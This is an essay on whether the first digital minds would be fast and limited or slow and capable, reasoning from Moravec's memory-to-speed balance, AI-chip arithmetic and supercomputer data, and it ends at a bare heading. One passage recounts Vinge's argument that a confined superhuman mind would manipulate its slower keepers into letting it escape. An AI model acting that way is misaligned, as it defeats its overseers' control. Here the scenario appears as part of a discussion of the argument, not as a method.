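# Fast but limited or slow but capable: whether digital minds would trade intelligence for speed

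## What speed and quality mean for a digital mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a program on a computer. Digital minds can differ in how fast they think and in how well they think. Speed is easiest to state relative to real time, the speed at which a living human brain runs. Suppose one digital mind has the abilities of an ordinary office worker and runs at ten times real time, so it finishes ten hours of human work in an hour. Suppose another matches the best living mathematicians, but its computer is so small for the job that it needs a month to do a day's worth of human thinking, which is about a thirtieth of real time. In a calendar year, the office worker does ten years of thinking and the mathematician does twelve days. The office worker is better suited to a backlog of insurance claims, but the mathematician's twelve days are more useful for a problem that no office worker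 has been able to solve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for such comparisons in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people in nearly every field. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote his definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

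Bostrom's simplest case of the speed form is a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. In the passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years of continuous work). The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Even at ten thousand times, a dropped teacup, which lands in under half a second, would seem to take more than an hour to fall.

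Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence requires at least human speed, so the slow mathematician belongs to none of his three forms of superintelligence, however brilliant it is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also ties speed and quality together. It sets the bar for artificial superintelligence at beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and adds that the machine should finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. That definition is reasonable for marking out a very powerful system, but it is less useful to someone choosing which mind to run on one computer, who needs to measure speed and quality separately.

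### Serial speed, throughput and quality

A digital mind's "speed" can mean either its serial speed or its throughput. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares intelligence to baking, where a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. These correspond to serial speed, throughput and quality.

Serial speed is how fast one mind completes a line of thought in which each step needs the result of the last. One task that depends on it is a puzzle that MIT researchers announced in 1999. The solver squares the number 2, keeps the remainder after dividing by a certain very large number, squares that remainder, and repeats this about 80 trillion times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before (Rivest, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, 2019). According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle,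 and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), a self-taught Belgian programmer named Bernard Fabrot solved it after three and a half years of computing, fifteen years earlier than the researchers had expected. His computer did about 700,000 squarings a second.

Throughput is the total thinking done per second by all copies of a mind on some hardware. A thousand copies of the office worker clear a thousand insurance claims in the time one copy needs for one. For a company with a backlog, that is as good as a thousandfold speed-up, but it barely helps a customer waiting on a single claim. Many tasks fall between these two cases. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, where a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one.

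The guide also argues that a single fast mind can do nearly anything that a comparable group can, since it can do the parts of a job in turn and spends no time on meetings and messages. The author's one doubt is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but the author notes that a fast mind could vary its own approach over time. If that is right, serial speed is more useful than throughput, though it is also harder to increase. Adding computers increases throughput, but many of the most useful algorithms do not split easily into parts that run side by side, as Bostrom points out in the extract that makes up AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Genewein and colleagues expect designers to increase both speed and throughput, and they allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

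A mind's quality is the range of problems it can solve, however long it takes. Quality matters when a proof needs an idea that most people would never have. The mathematician, running at a thirtieth of real time, would sort the post no better than the office worker and much more slowly. Quality can sometimes replace speed. The very large number in the MIT puzzle is the product of two primes, and anyone who knows them, as Rivest does because he set the puzzle, can skip nearly all of the squarings. A mind that could work out the primes itself could do in moments what took Fabrot's computer years.

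The border between speed and quality is a little blurred, because solving a problem "at all" has to mean solving it within a time that someone would be willing to wait. Nobody has unlimited time, and for the people waiting, a mind that would need ten million years to stumble on an answer cannot solve the problem. Still, quality is more than speed. Given unlimited time and enough paper, a patient person could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can, so no computable problem would be out of reach, but the person would first need the instructions, and writing them is usually the hard part.

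### Vinge's fast dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew much the same distinction two decades before Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely confined. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely give the masters helpful advice that also led to an escape. He called this fast-thinking form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he admitted that it was hard to say what it would be. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

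Even with a thousand years to think, a dog would probably not prove a theorem, because speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do. This intuition is strong but untested, since nobody has run a dog's mind at any speed. By the same reasoning, speed is worth much more to a person. People read, keep notes and build on earlier work, so ten years of a person's thinking can contain things that no single year would.

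Vinge suspected that even people would eventually stop benefiting from thinking faster. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for a mind running a million times faster. He also wrote in the essay that a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years.

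He also wrote that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast. Rewiring changes a mind's quality, and a fast enough mind might be able to rewire itself. Bostrom uses this idea when he distinguishes what a superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. *Superintelligence 5* explains that the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the others, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. This works only for a mind that can already design a better one. A superintelligence could do that and the dog could not, but whether the fast office worker could is an open question.

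### One chip and its numbers

A digital mind's speed and maximum size depend on the chip it runs on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, is a convenient example, though Nvidia has since released faster ones.

- Memory capacity is how much data the chip can hold ready for use. NVIDIA gives 80 gigabytes, or 80 billion bytes.
- Memory bandwidth is how much data can move each second between that memory and the units that do the arithmetic. For the H100 it is 3.35 terabytes, or 3.35 trillion bytes, a second.
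- Operations per second is how many additions and multiplications the arithmetic units can perform. The specification sheet has 1,979 trillion for numbers stored in two bytes each, but that figure needs correcting.

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, corrects this figure. An H100 reaches the advertised rate only when the data contain a regular pattern of zeros that it can skip. Otherwise its true peak is half that, just under 1,000 trillion operations a second. The peak doubles to just under 2,000 trillion for numbers stored in a single byte. In ordinary use, the chip reaches about 80 to 85 per cent of its peak.

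Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are neural networks, which consist mostly of stored numbers called parameters. Each parameter is roughly comparable to the strength of a connection between two neurons. A parameter usually takes one or two bytes, so an H100 can hold at most 80 billion one-byte parameters or 40 billion two-byte ones, less the space the model needs for its working data. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Juniper (2024), a maker of network equipment, gives the example of "unhappy", which a model might split into "un" and "happy".

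A forward pass is one run of an input through the network. The model processes all the tokens of a question together, then writes the answer one token at a time. Each pass produces a token, which the model adds to the text before the next pass begins. Because each pass needs the result of the last, as in the MIT puzzle, the model's serial speed depends on how quickly one pass can follow another.

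A model with 69 billion one-byte parameters just fits on an H100. A pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, according to *How fast can an LLM go?*, an online explainer on running language models. For one token, that is 138 billion operations, which the chip can do in about 0.07 milliseconds. But the pass also has to read all 69 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which at 3.35 terabytes a second takes about 20 milliseconds, some 300 times as long. The arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. When a model writes, memory bandwidth "almost always" sets the pace, according to *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research centre imec.

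Operators fill the idle time with other people's questions, because many conversations can share one reading of the parameters. *Inference Arithmetic* calculates that a model of this size, serving 64 users at once on hardware with twice the bandwidth of an H100, gives each user a new token every 12.75 milliseconds. By the same formula, a lone user would get one about every 10 milliseconds. Serving 64 users instead of one slows each user by about a fifth but raises total throughput about fiftyfold. An advertised rate of thousands of tokens a second may therefore be a poor guide to how fast any one copy of the model is thinking.

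### Two separate questions

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to decide what to run on them, and the choice depends partly on whether better models are slower. For language models of a simple design, they probably are when the improvement comes from size, because a model with twice the parameters takes twice as long to read from memory and so produces tokens half as fast. Better training or a better method can also improve quality, and need not slow the model down. Evidence is needed to establish how steep the trade-off is and whether it holds for other kinds of mind.

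The other question is whether people will first run a fast mind of limited ability or a slow one of great ability. A trade-off does not settle this, because it shows only what is lost with each choice. Someone with the mathematician's program and enough memory could run it on a slow processor and wait a month for each day of thought. The roboticist Hans Moravec measures a computer's balance by its time constant, which is its memory divided by its speed, and this measure gives one reason to expect the fast, limited mind first.

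Vinge had a different reason. He wrote that weak hardware might support a human-equivalent mind if people settled for one that was "literally slow", but called this far-fetched. He thought it much more likely that the software would take many false starts, and that hardware would be substantially more powerful than a brain by the time the software worked. The first such mind could then be fast because it arrived late, even if there were no trade-off between speed and quality. If people instead ran a highly capable mind far below real time before anyone had a quick, limited one, the prediction about order would be wrong, but the trade-off could still be real.

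## The argument from the balance of memory and speed

The argument for expecting fast but limited minds to come first starts from how people build and buy computers. No one seems to have published it as a single argument. In the 1990s, Moravec supplied the central idea that computers keep a roughly fixed balance between memory and speed, and later writers added calculations about today's AI chips. Together, their claims form an argument with four premises.

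1. Manufacturers give computers about as much memory as they need to run current programs at a pace that suits people.
2. The quality of a mind depends heavily on its size, and therefore on how much memory it takes up.
3. A mind small enough to fit in such a computer's memory runs at human speed or faster.
4. A large mind running slowly needs far more memory, for each unit of speed, than the computers on the market have.

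If all four are true, the first digital minds will be fast but limited. Large, capable minds will have to wait for computers with enough memory to hold them, and those computers will also be fast enough to run them quickly. Nobody will run a brilliant mathematician at a thirtieth of real time, because nobody sells a computer that has enough memory to hold such a mind but is slow enough to run it at that speed.

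### Moravec's time constant

The first premise comes from *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), a book chapter that compares computers with nervous systems. Moravec observed that the earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. Both figures were a million for medium-sized computers of 1980, a billion for the supercomputers of 1990, and a trillion for the largest machines of 1998. Memory and speed had each grown hundreds of millions of times, but the ratio between them had hardly changed.

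This ratio is the time constant, or roughly how long a machine takes to run once through its memory. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A computer with one megabyte of memory per MIPS has a time constant of one second, which he called "a nice human interval".

His best illustration is Apple's early Macintosh line. The four models below all ran at half a MIPS but had different amounts of memory. Each time constant is the model's memory divided by its speed, using his figures.

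| Model | Memory | Time constant | Moravec's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh (1984) | 1/8 megabyte | 0.25 seconds | Very fast for its day |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 megabyte | 1 second | Ran larger programs at a tolerable speed |
| Mac Plus | 1 megabyte | 2 seconds | Verging on slow |
| Mac Classic | 4 megabytes | 8 seconds | Intolerably slow |

The extra memory made the Classic slow because people used it for larger programs, which took the processor longer to get through. A small program presumably ran about as fast on the Classic as on the original. Apple soon put processors ten times faster into the same case, which would bring four megabytes back to a time constant of 0.8 seconds.

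Moravec thought that customers keep the ratio of memory to speed steady by spending their next dollar on whichever would help them more. They buy memory if their programs run instantly but the larger ones won't load, and speed if their programs load but run too slowly. Over time, the typical computer comes to hold about the largest program that a person is willing to wait for.

Moravec gives only one round number for each period, so the ratio could have drifted several-fold without showing up. He also lists machines far from the one-second balance. Audio and video processors and the controllers of high-performance aircraft have many MIPS for each megabyte because they have to react faster than a person. Time-lapse security cameras and automatic data libraries have many megabytes for each MIPS. He guesses that plants might remember a lot and process it slowly, and that flying insects, which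 seem a few times faster than people, might have more MIPS than megabytes. The one-second balance therefore describes computers that people sit in front of, and a builder with a different purpose can choose a different ratio.

### The brain on the same scale

Moravec then estimated where a human brain would fall on this scale. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and picks out edges and movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to 100 million instructions per image and a billion per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS.

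He assumed that the brain stores most of what it knows in its synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each holds about one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, that comes to 100 terabytes, or 100 million megabytes. Dividing this by 100 million MIPS gives one second, the same as for a well-balanced computer.

Moravec attributed this match to human choices, not to a law of nature. He wrote that people configure computers to interact with them at human time scales, so the computers end up with a human ratio of memory to speed. His estimates of the brain's memory and speed are also rough. The figure of one byte per synapse is a guess, and the speed figure assumes very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at a time. That allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec said was probably not enough to simulate a real one.

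The largest computers of 1998 did a trillion calculations a second and had a trillion bytes of memory. If the estimate is about right, they had about a hundredth of the brain's speed and a hundredth of its memory. One of them could have run a mind a hundredth of the size of a human one at full human speed, but a brain-sized mind would not have fitted in its memory, even to run at a hundredth of real time.

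### Why a mind that fits runs fast

The same reasoning works for a computer of any size. Suppose a computer has *M* bytes of memory and does *S* operations a second, so its time constant *T* is *M*/*S*. A mind takes up *m* bytes, and one second of its thinking takes *r* operations for every byte. Then:

- The mind needs *r* × *m* operations for each second of thought, so it runs at *S*/(*r* × *m*) times real time.
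- The mind has to fit in memory, so *m* is at most *M*.
- Its speed is therefore at least *S*/(*r* × *M*), which equals 1/(*r* × *T*).

On Moravec's figures, a brain does 100 trillion operations a second on 100 trillion bytes, so *r* is 1. With a time constant of one second, the minimum speed for any mind that fits in memory is real time. A mind a tenth as large as the largest that fits would run ten times faster on the same machine. The minimum doesn't depend on the computer's size, because a larger computer with the same balance holds a larger mind and runs it no slower.

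This is the strongest part of the argument, but it depends on *r*, and an old estimate of *r* supports the opposite conclusion. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) agreed with Moravec that computers have always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. But in a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the brain, signals would cross each synapse about 100 times a second on his figures, and a synapse probably stores about one byte. At one operation per signal, *r* is 100, not 1. A balanced computer just large enough to hold the simulation would run it at a hundredth of real time. Bostrom concluded that speed, rather than memory, would be the bottleneck for simulations at this level of detail.

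If he was right, the first full-sized brain emulation would be slow and capable, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Bostrom allowed that Moravec's shortcut of imitating a thousand neurons at once could reduce the need for speed to perhaps a tenth of the need for memory. He expected the shortcut to save much memory too, so he still focused on speed. Whether emulations would first be slow and capable or fast and limited therefore depends largely on how much detail they have to copy, which nobody knew in 1998.

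### A hundred trillion parameters on today's chips

Today's AI chips have much less memory relative to their speed than Moravec's computers did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and does roughly 2,000 trillion one-byte operations a second, which gives a time constant of about 40 millionths of a second. Memory bandwidth usually limits speed, so the time the chip takes to read all its memory once is a better guide to how fast a large mind would run.

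Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that for a fixed energy budget, the faster a machine's clock runs, the less memory it can reach. A brain has an enormous memory and takes fewer than a thousand steps a second. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the family of chips that includes the H100, take about a billion steps a second but have much less memory. Cannell estimated that one 2021 GPU had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which together would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies. He remarked in discussion that GPUs are very good at simulating insect brains at high speed, but that intelligence requires networks on the scale of a large brain.

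Erdil (2023), in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, made the same comparison for the H100. He estimated that it has about as much computing power as a human brain. But the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing the brain's synapses would probably take about 100 terabytes.

A calculation with round numbers shows how speed follows from memory. Take a network of 100 trillion one-byte parameters, one for each synapse.

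1. The network takes up 100 terabytes. At 80 gigabytes a chip, it needs 1,250 H100s.
2. Each chip reads its own 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second, which takes 24 milliseconds. If all the chips read at the same time, the whole network also takes 24 milliseconds, so it can make about 40 passes a second.
3. At two operations per parameter, a pass needs 200 trillion. The 1,250 chips can together do about 2.5 million trillion operations a second, enough for 12,500 passes. One copy of the network uses only 40 of them, so by arithmetic alone the chips could serve about 300 copies, and still well over a hundred at the rates that chips reach in ordinary use.
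4. Someone who couldn't afford the chips might keep the network on a disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second. One pass would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

For a language model, 40 passes a second means 40 tokens a second. Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, puts ordinary reading at about five words a second and speaking at perhaps half that, so the model would write roughly ten times faster than a person talks. Bostrom considered brain emulations that update every 10 milliseconds and ones that update every millisecond. If each update takes one pass, the chips would run both kinds slower than real time, the first at 0.4 times real time and the second at about 0.04 times.

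On these numbers, neither fast memory nor a disk gives a buyer a capable mind that runs ten or thirty times slower than a person, the speeds at which the trade-off would be most interesting. A buyer with enough fast memory to hold the network gets a mind that writes faster than people talk, along with the computing power for hundreds of copies. A buyer who saves money by using a disk gets a mind that needs more than eleven days to write a hundred tokens.

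#### What the calculation leaves out

The 24 milliseconds is an ideal figure, calculated as if the parameters filled every byte of memory, every chip read at its advertised rate, and the chips took no time to exchange results. In practice, each copy also needs memory for its working data.

The last of these assumptions matters most. Erdil worked through a smaller case, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 H100s. Each chip held a twentieth of every layer, so all 20 worked on each layer together. Reading the parameters took about 27 milliseconds, and passing results between chips, over links that carry about 1 terabyte a second, added to that time. Splitting every layer across 1,250 chips would be far harder. In practice, engineers split each layer within a group of chips, and the groups work in turn, each passing its results to the next.

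*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives the memory of such groups, so the calculation can be redone. An H100 server has eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's later GB200 system joins all the chips in a rack into one group with 14 terabytes, which it can read in 24 milliseconds. The table shows how long one pass of the 100-trillion-parameter network would take, counting only the time to read the parameters.

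| Where the network is | Time for one pass |
|---|---|
| 1,250 H100s, all working together on every layer | 24 milliseconds |
| GB200 racks taking turns | about 0.17 seconds |
| H100 servers of eight chips taking turns | about 3.7 seconds |
| Single H100s taking turns | about 30 seconds |
| One disk at 10 gigabytes a second | 2.8 hours |

The same 1,250 H100s could therefore produce a token every 24 milliseconds or every 30 seconds, depending on how well they work together. In servers of eight, they would write at roughly a tenth of the speed of speech. That would be a slow but capable mind, running on chips that companies could buy in large numbers in 2023.

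With enough memory, the chips would have high total throughput however they are linked. While one server works on one copy's token, the other servers can work on other copies, so the cluster still finishes a pass about every 24 milliseconds. But each copy runs at high serial speed only if the chips also have fast links. The argument's third premise is therefore safest for a mind that fits on one chip or one tightly linked group. For larger minds, running at "human speed or faster" depends on networking as much as on memory.

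The gap in the middle of the table may close soon, though. Nesov expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems to put 110 terabytes of memory in one group and read all of it in about 13 milliseconds. He thinks AI companies will have these systems in large enough numbers by 2028. In the ideal case, one system could hold the whole network and make around 80 passes a second.

Nesov also describes a case from 2024 that is close to what the argument predicts. He estimates that the ideal model size for the computing power companies had for training that year was about 4.2 trillion parameters, but the hardware for running models could handle only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at a good speed. The models therefore had to be much smaller than the ideal or else be "slow and expensive". Companies don't disclose these sizes, so he infers them from chip supplies and published training results, but the episode shows how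 hardware can push developers towards a smaller, faster model when they could train a better one.

### Whether buyers would pay for a slow mind

The most obvious weakness in the fourth premise is that the balance of memory and speed depends on what people want to buy. If slow, capable minds were valuable, buyers would spend their next dollar on memory. The customers in Moravec's example rejected the Mac Classic because they had to sit in front of it while it worked, but someone waiting for a cure for a disease might be more patient.

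The market for AI chips does respond to demand for memory. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reports that in less than three years, memory per GPU grew from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on the GB300, while bandwidth grew from 3.4 to 8 terabytes a second. Memory became the largest single cost in the GB300's chip package. Because bandwidth grew too, the time needed to read the whole memory rose only from 24 to 36 milliseconds. Nesov gives 13 milliseconds for Rubin, the next design. Buyers have paid for much more memory but have also insisted on speed. A mind that ran a hundred times slower than today's would need a hundredfold change in the balance between memory and speed, and nothing in these figures suggests that chip makers are heading that way.

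Part of the reason is that a slow mind has to compete with people already available. In 1998 the most powerful experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and, by Moravec's estimate, were close to matching the brain's computing power. He asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". This is a good reason not to run a slow mind of ordinary ability, but it doesn't apply to a mind that can do what no person can, because it has no cheaper substitute. So the fourth premise is more convincing for minds up to about human level than for minds far beyond it.

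The savings from sharing a model among many users also make a slow mind with one owner less likely. Erdil estimated that an individual who wanted to run a large model at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times what a company pays to serve the same model to many users at once. He calculated that a service would need at least about 144,000 customers, each using it for ten minutes a day, to keep its chips busy. A company with that many customers would probably prefer not to make them wait for a slow model.

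The economist Robin Hanson has made an opposing argument about a future economy of brain emulations, which Grace (2015) reports in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An emulation that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice as much computing power, but about the same amount of memory to hold its brain. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main cost, and after that it saves very little. Hanson used estimates of the brain's needs and the prices of computing and memory at the time to calculate that the slowest emulations would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

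If memory is that cheap compared with computing power, a group short of computing power could run a full-sized mind slowly long before anyone could afford to run it quickly. This directly challenges the fourth premise, but the strength of the challenge depends on how slowly the mind would run. If an emulation needs 100 passes for each second of thought, the disk in the earlier calculation would run it at a millionth of human speed, the fast end of Hanson's range. The mind would do about half a minute of thinking in a calendar year. That might be a cheap way to keep someone in storage, but it wouldn't be much use for research.

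The more serious challenge to the premise comes from cheaper storage between these extremes. The network could be split across a hundred disks of the same speed, each holding one terabyte, and read in 100 seconds. Ordinary computer memory is faster still. A patient buyer could get a mind that writes a token every few seconds or minutes without using AI chips to hold it. The hardware already allows this, so the question is whether anyone would want it.

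A machine could also hold a large mind without reading all of it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) notes that people often fail to remember something until a friend reminds them. This wouldn't happen if the brain searched everything it knew several times a second, so Byrnes concludes that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment. A digital mind built the same way could keep its dormant knowledge in slow, cheap storage and fetch parts of it as needed. Large language models already do something similar with computation. Nesov estimates that in 2026 a model uses only about an eighth of its parameters for each token. If this approach went far enough, a large mind could be fairly quick, and there would be no need for a machine with plenty of memory but little speed.

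### How much memory a capable mind needs

People disputed the second premise, that quality depends on size, long before GPUs existed. In his later essay *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls deciding that human-like AI would need "enormously more memory" and enormously more speed. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, wrote that existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. AI researchers' computers at the time ran at about one MIPS.

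For some narrow tasks, McCarthy's side has a point. Byrnes notes that a program with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play chess better than any person, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. The question is whether general ability can also fit in a small amount of memory.

Byrnes thinks it can. His first estimate was that an adult human brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge that a language model of 2022 also had, such as vocabulary and facts about insects. By comparison with those models, he thought this tenth would compress to about 10 billion bits, so the whole cortex would hold about 100 billion bits, or a little over 10 gigabytes. As a check, he pointed out that someone would store 10 gigabytes by permanently remembering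 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate that seemed to him, if anything, too high.

Byrnes argues that the brain has 100 trillion synapses because they do calculations as well as store information. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to represent it. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately in each small patch of the field of view, whereas a computer program can learn this once and reuse the result everywhere.

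Byrnes gave 75 per cent odds that one gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough to run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. In 2024 he became less confident about his memory estimate, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised about 9,000 books almost word for word. He now prefers to put the memory needed at no more than about 100 gigabytes, but he kept the 75 per cent odds.

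Cannell disagreed when he saw a draft. According to Byrnes, Cannell thought that storing human memory in less space would greatly increase the computation needed to use it, and that people are too capable to store less than a language model does. Byrnes replied that GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, seems to do more thinking per operation than the cortex, which is hard to explain if the brain's bulky storage exists to save computation. One of the main doubts he listed was that he might be wrong and a capable AI would need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory.

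The two positions differ by a factor of a thousand. If a human-level mind needs 100 gigabytes, it would fit on two H100s. Each chip would read its 50 gigabytes in about 15 milliseconds, so the mind could make up to about 67 passes a second. The first highly capable mind would then be fast from the start, and the argument would be wrong that fast early minds must be limited.

But Byrnes is describing what is possible after people have had about three years to make the programs more efficient, and the first version could be much larger. One reason he gives is that training a large model and then compressing it usually works better than training a small one directly, perhaps because the large model has room for many hypotheses that turn out to be false. If so, the first capable mind would be large during training, and a smaller version would come later, perhaps soon after. This fits the second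 premise better than his estimate does on its own.

### More time instead of more memory

The last objection is that a mind can become better without becoming larger. A developer can let a finished system spend more computation on each problem, for example by trying many solutions and keeping the best one. This needs little or no change to the hardware. In the earlier formula, a small mind does more operations before it answers, so the minimum speed still applies to each step but not to the finished work.

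Finnveden came closest to publishing the argument's conclusion, though for a different reason. Training a language model takes far more computing power than running it, so the training hardware can afterwards run an enormous number of copies. He estimated that a model trained on a large fraction of the world's AI chips could produce at least 23 million tokens a second on the same hardware, enough for a little under 500,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. With so many tokens available, AI could take over AI research while each token was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. He therefore expected many mediocre minds to exist before the first brilliant one.

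Finnveden expected most of these mediocre minds' collective ability to come from thinking for a long time, dividing up tasks, and generating huge numbers of possible solutions to choose from. Someone who saw only the answers might mistake the whole system for a single, very clever AI. In that case the slow, capable mind and the fast, limited one could be the same program on the same chips, and the difference would be how long its users let it run.

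Greenblatt (2024), in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, drew the opposite conclusion about order. He argued that if developers can improve quality by giving AIs more time to think, the first AIs to match top human experts may be expensive, scarce and possibly slow. His rough calculation assumed that such an AI would at first cost ten times as much as a human expert. A leading company's hardware would then do the work of about 20,000 experts, whereas earlier estimates had put the number in the tens or hundreds of millions. He expected this period to be short because AI has been getting cheaper so quickly, and he thought three months or less was plausible.

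## What computing history shows about the balance

Moravec's evidence for a steady balance between memory and speed was one round number for each period, ending in 1998. Engineers had talked about a natural balance long before his chapter. They have since published exact memory sizes and speeds for the largest machines, which allow a stricter test of the first premise.

### Amdahl's rule

In the 1960s the IBM mainframe designer Gene Amdahl proposed a rule of thumb for a balanced computer. For every million instructions it carries out per second, it should have one megabyte of memory and be able to move one megabit of data in or out per second. The memory part of the rule amounts to a time constant of one second.

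*Amdahl's Rule* (Flynn, 1991) reports Amdahl's explanation of where these numbers came from. The data-transfer figure came from studies of real workloads, including two months of measurements at the Livermore laboratory, where programs moved between 1.0 and 1.2 bits per instruction. The memory figure partly reflected the high price of memory for IBM's 709 series. On the later 7090, Amdahl found that two megabytes for every million instructions per second was more reasonable, and that value still held when he designed the 360 and 370 mainframes. The 370 could not use more than 16 megabytes, and once customers reached that limit, faster processors got no more work done. By Amdahl's revised figure, customers should reach it at about eight million instructions per second.

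So the rule held for mainframes to within a factor of two, but Amdahl's reasons for it differed from Moravec's. Moravec thought people keep the ratio near one second because they sit in front of the machine and wait. Amdahl's customers mostly ran business programs, which *Re: Amdahl's law(s)* (1988), a newsgroup post, describes as mainly big sorting jobs. Many users shared each mainframe, and its owner wanted the most work per dollar. The one-second balance may therefore have begun as a way to get good throughput, and human patience may have played little part.

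The rule held up well for business computers. Gray and Shenay (2000) concluded in *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering* that Amdahl's ratios needed only slight revision after 35 years. The main change they noted was that systems used more memory.

### Supercomputers since 1998

The largest scientific machines moved in the opposite direction. The table shows each machine's memory divided by its speed. *Towards Parallel Computing on the Internet* gives the memory size of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, and Bell's *History of Supercomputers* (2013) gives its speed. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Khan, Sim and colleagues, 2021) gives both figures for Summit, an American machine. For El Capitan, which led the world ranking in November 2025, the memory size comes from an online profile, *El Capitan*, and the speed from TOP500's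 *HPCG* (2025).

| Machine | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (trillion operations a second) | Time constant (seconds) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machines of 1998 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Moravec |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | *Towards Parallel Computing on the Internet*; Bell |
| Summit (2018) | 2,802 | 143,500 | 0.02 | Khan and colleagues |
| El Capitan (2024) | 5,702 | 1,809,000 | 0.003 | *El Capitan*; TOP500 |

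The time constant fell about three-hundredfold in 26 years. Kogge and Dally (2022) report in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* that memory per unit of speed has fallen more than tenfold since 2008 for the top-ranked machines.

Part of the recent drop comes from a change in design. Summit and its 2022 successor, Frontier, had slow memory attached to their ordinary processors and fast memory attached to their GPUs. El Capitan has only the fast kind. *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) lists the two kinds separately for Summit and Frontier. If we count only fast memory, the time constant was about 3 milliseconds for Summit, 5 for Frontier and 3 for El Capitan, so it has been roughly level since 2018.

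Moravec was therefore wrong that the ratio stays constant, at least for supercomputers, but this strengthens the argument he inspired, because a shorter time constant raises the minimum speed of any mind that fits. A mind that does one operation per byte for each second of thought would run at about 300 times real time or more on El Capitan. Bostrom expected a detailed brain simulation that does a hundred operations per byte to run at a hundredth of real time on a balanced computer, but on El Capitan it would run at about three times real time. Both El Capitan figures assume that memory can deliver data as fast as the processors use it, and on modern machines it usually can't.

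### The memory wall

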